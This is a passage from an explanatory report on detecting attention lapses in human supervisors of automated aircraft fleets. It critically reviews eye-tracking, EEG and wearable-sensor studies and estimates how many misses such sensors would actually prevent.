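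Parsons and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that engagement helps, because detection itself did not decline when people could destroy the threats they found. But in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people got worse at detecting an engine failure only if they also had other tasks. An extra task is therefore more likely to help if it requires the supervisor to look at the aircraft, for example to choose which one to inspect next based on their recent readings.

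A display could also make monitoring easier by graphing aircraft 12's battery drain on recent flights, so the supervisor would not have to compare new readings with old ones from memory. The graph would help even if attention did not decline over time, because a new supervisor could see the same history after a handover. None of the trials described here tested such a graph with a fleet.

### Estimating lapses from eye movements

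A company could try to detect when a particular supervisor has stopped paying attention, instead of prompting everyone. An eye tracker uses infrared light and cameras to record where a person looks. Software counts fixations (pauses on one spot), saccades (quick jumps between spots) and blinks.

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tracked the eyes of 12 volunteers who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with waits of 8 to 92 seconds between the changes they had to judge. When the wait was longer, the volunteers made fewer saccades and longer fixations before the change, and responded at most about a quarter of a second more slowly.

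Time on task had a different effect. People blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which suggests they were becoming less alert, but they did not respond more slowly or make more errors. An alarm triggered by increased blinking would therefore have interrupted people who were still performing well.

Ficarella and colleagues then tried to predict from the eye data whether each response would be slow or fast for that person. For each volunteer, they trained a model on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times with different splits. At best, the predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were evenly balanced, a model this accurate would flag 56 of every 100 slow responses and wrongly flag 44 of every 100 fast ones. Each model was trained and tested on the same person's data, so the result does not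 show whether a model trained on one person would work for anyone else.

The researchers also did not try to predict misses, because they excluded trials in which people gave no response. They reported that these made up about 10% of the trials. However, 12 people with 152 required responses each should have provided 1,824 trials, and the analysis included 1,533, so 16% were missing. The excluded trials may matter most for fleet supervision, since some of them probably involved changes that the person did not notice.

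### Brain signals and the problem of truth

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slow rhythms called theta and alpha tend to strengthen as vigilance declines. Researchers can train a model to detect this pattern, but only if they can first identify when a person was vigilant.

Sebastiani and colleagues first tested 13 students, measuring performance by reaction time on a button-press test. They then applied what they had learned to the controllers in the Munich simulation. Accuracy reached 84% and fell only slightly when they reduced the number of electrodes to two. A two-electrode headset would be much easier to wear at work than the 61 electrodes the students wore.

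EEG monitoring would be hard to use for an eight-hour shift. The most accurate systems use conductive gel. Aich and colleagues explain that dry electrodes are more convenient but record a noisier signal, especially for the slow rhythms that matter most for monitoring vigilance. Sweat also changes their contact with the skin during a shift, so a change in the signal could come from the electrodes rather than the supervisor.

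Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2014), in *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model*, worked on a system to detect low vigilance in operators of uncrewed combat aircraft. For each operator, they trained one statistical model on EEG from difficult tasks and another on EEG from easy tasks. The system classified each new recording by which model it matched better. They reported satisfactory results.

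These labels rest on Galin and colleagues' hypothesis that harder tasks require more vigilance. Choi and colleagues tested it in a separate experiment, which also relied on EEG. That experiment could show that brain signals differ between easy and difficult tasks, but not that people miss more during easy ones. The system may therefore have learned to recognise easy work rather than poor attention. If so, it could classify a fleet supervisor as inattentive for most of an uneventful shift, even if the supervisor was checking every aircraft.

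Accuracy in the 20 modelling studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed ranged from 64% to 100%. The study that reached 100% classified mental workload and tested its model on the same people whose data had trained it. Kamrud and colleagues (2021) reported the 64% after testing their models on new people and a different task. The studies differ in other ways too, but a system is likely to perform worse on a new supervisor than its advertised accuracy suggests.

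### Wrist sensors

In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) tested 38 controllers before and after a real shift and 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. They used a Garmin watch, which is easier to wear than an EEG headset, and combined heart rate, variation between heartbeats, blood oxygen, breathing rate and the watch's own stress score into a single index.

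The index fell between the two measurements, and the drop was statistically significant among the trainees but not the working controllers. The index changed in the expected direction for 68% to 80% of people, compared with 33% to 55% for a three-minute reaction test.

This comparison does not show that the watch detects poor vigilance better than the reaction test. The index distinguishes people before work from people after work, and their hearts may slow after a shift simply because they are relieved to have finished. A higher index went with slower reactions among trainees but not among controllers. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that the index could reflect something other than vigilance.

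The study also trained five standard machine-learning models to tell the two measurements apart. When trained on one group and tested on the other, every model failed in at least one direction. The study's own index still showed a change in both directions, which is encouraging. But each reading lasted about two minutes and none took place during work, so the study could not test whether the watch detects a lapse mid-shift.

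| Study | Signal | How the researchers established the truth | Test on new people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ficarella and colleagues | Eye movements | Response slower or faster than that person's median | No | 56% accuracy at best |
| Sebastiani and colleagues | EEG | Reaction times in the laboratory; an automated scenario expected to lower controllers' vigilance | Choice of electrodes carried over from students to controllers | Up to 84% accuracy |
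| Choi and colleagues | EEG | Easy tasks counted as low vigilance | No; a separate model for each operator | "Satisfactory" |
| Aich and colleagues (watch) | Heart, breathing and blood oxygen | Before or after work | Yes, between controllers and trainees | All five standard models failed in at least one direction |

### From detecting a lapse to preventing a miss

Even an accurate sensor would produce many false alarms about inattention. Suppose it checks the supervisor every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift, and the supervisor is inattentive at 5% of the checks. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, whether or not the supervisor is attentive, it will flag about four real lapses and 18 false ones each shift.

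Most real lapses are harmless too, because nothing is wrong with the aircraft at the time. Suppose the supervisor misses half of all unalerted anomalies, or one every 250 shifts, and half of those misses result from a lapse. If the sensor detects 80% of these lapses and a prompt then leads the supervisor to the fault half the time, it prevents one miss every 1,250 shifts, or about five years of work, and gives about 23,000 false prompts over the same period. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a sensor's accuracy is a poor measure of how many misses it would prevent.

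False prompts may be tolerable if they only make the supervisor glance at the display, but a timer could give such prompts without recording anyone's brain activity or heart rate. Managers could also use those recordings to punish staff, a risk that Aich and colleagues raise in the watch study.

Two systems in the review of air traffic studies responded automatically to the operator's state. In one, by Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), the simulator changed its level of automation when an EEG measure of vigilance crossed a threshold. The vigilance score of the 14 participants rose from 0.42 to 0.51. That score came from the same kind of brain signal that triggered the change, so the rise does not show that the participants would have detected more conflicts. The approach would also be hard for a fleet company to copy, because a supervisor cannot fly 20 aircraft manually to stay alert.

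To find out whether a sensor prevents misses, a company could give one group of supervisors prompts when the sensor detects a lapse, a second group the same number of prompts at random times, and a third group no prompts. It would then insert artificial faults and count how many each group detected. If the first two groups did equally well, the sensor would be unnecessary.

Without estimating the supervisor's state of mind, an eye tracker could also record when they last looked at each line on the status list and highlight any aircraft they had not looked at for ten minutes. This would direct the supervisor to aircraft 12 rather than just to the screen, but they would still have to recognise that its battery was draining too fast.
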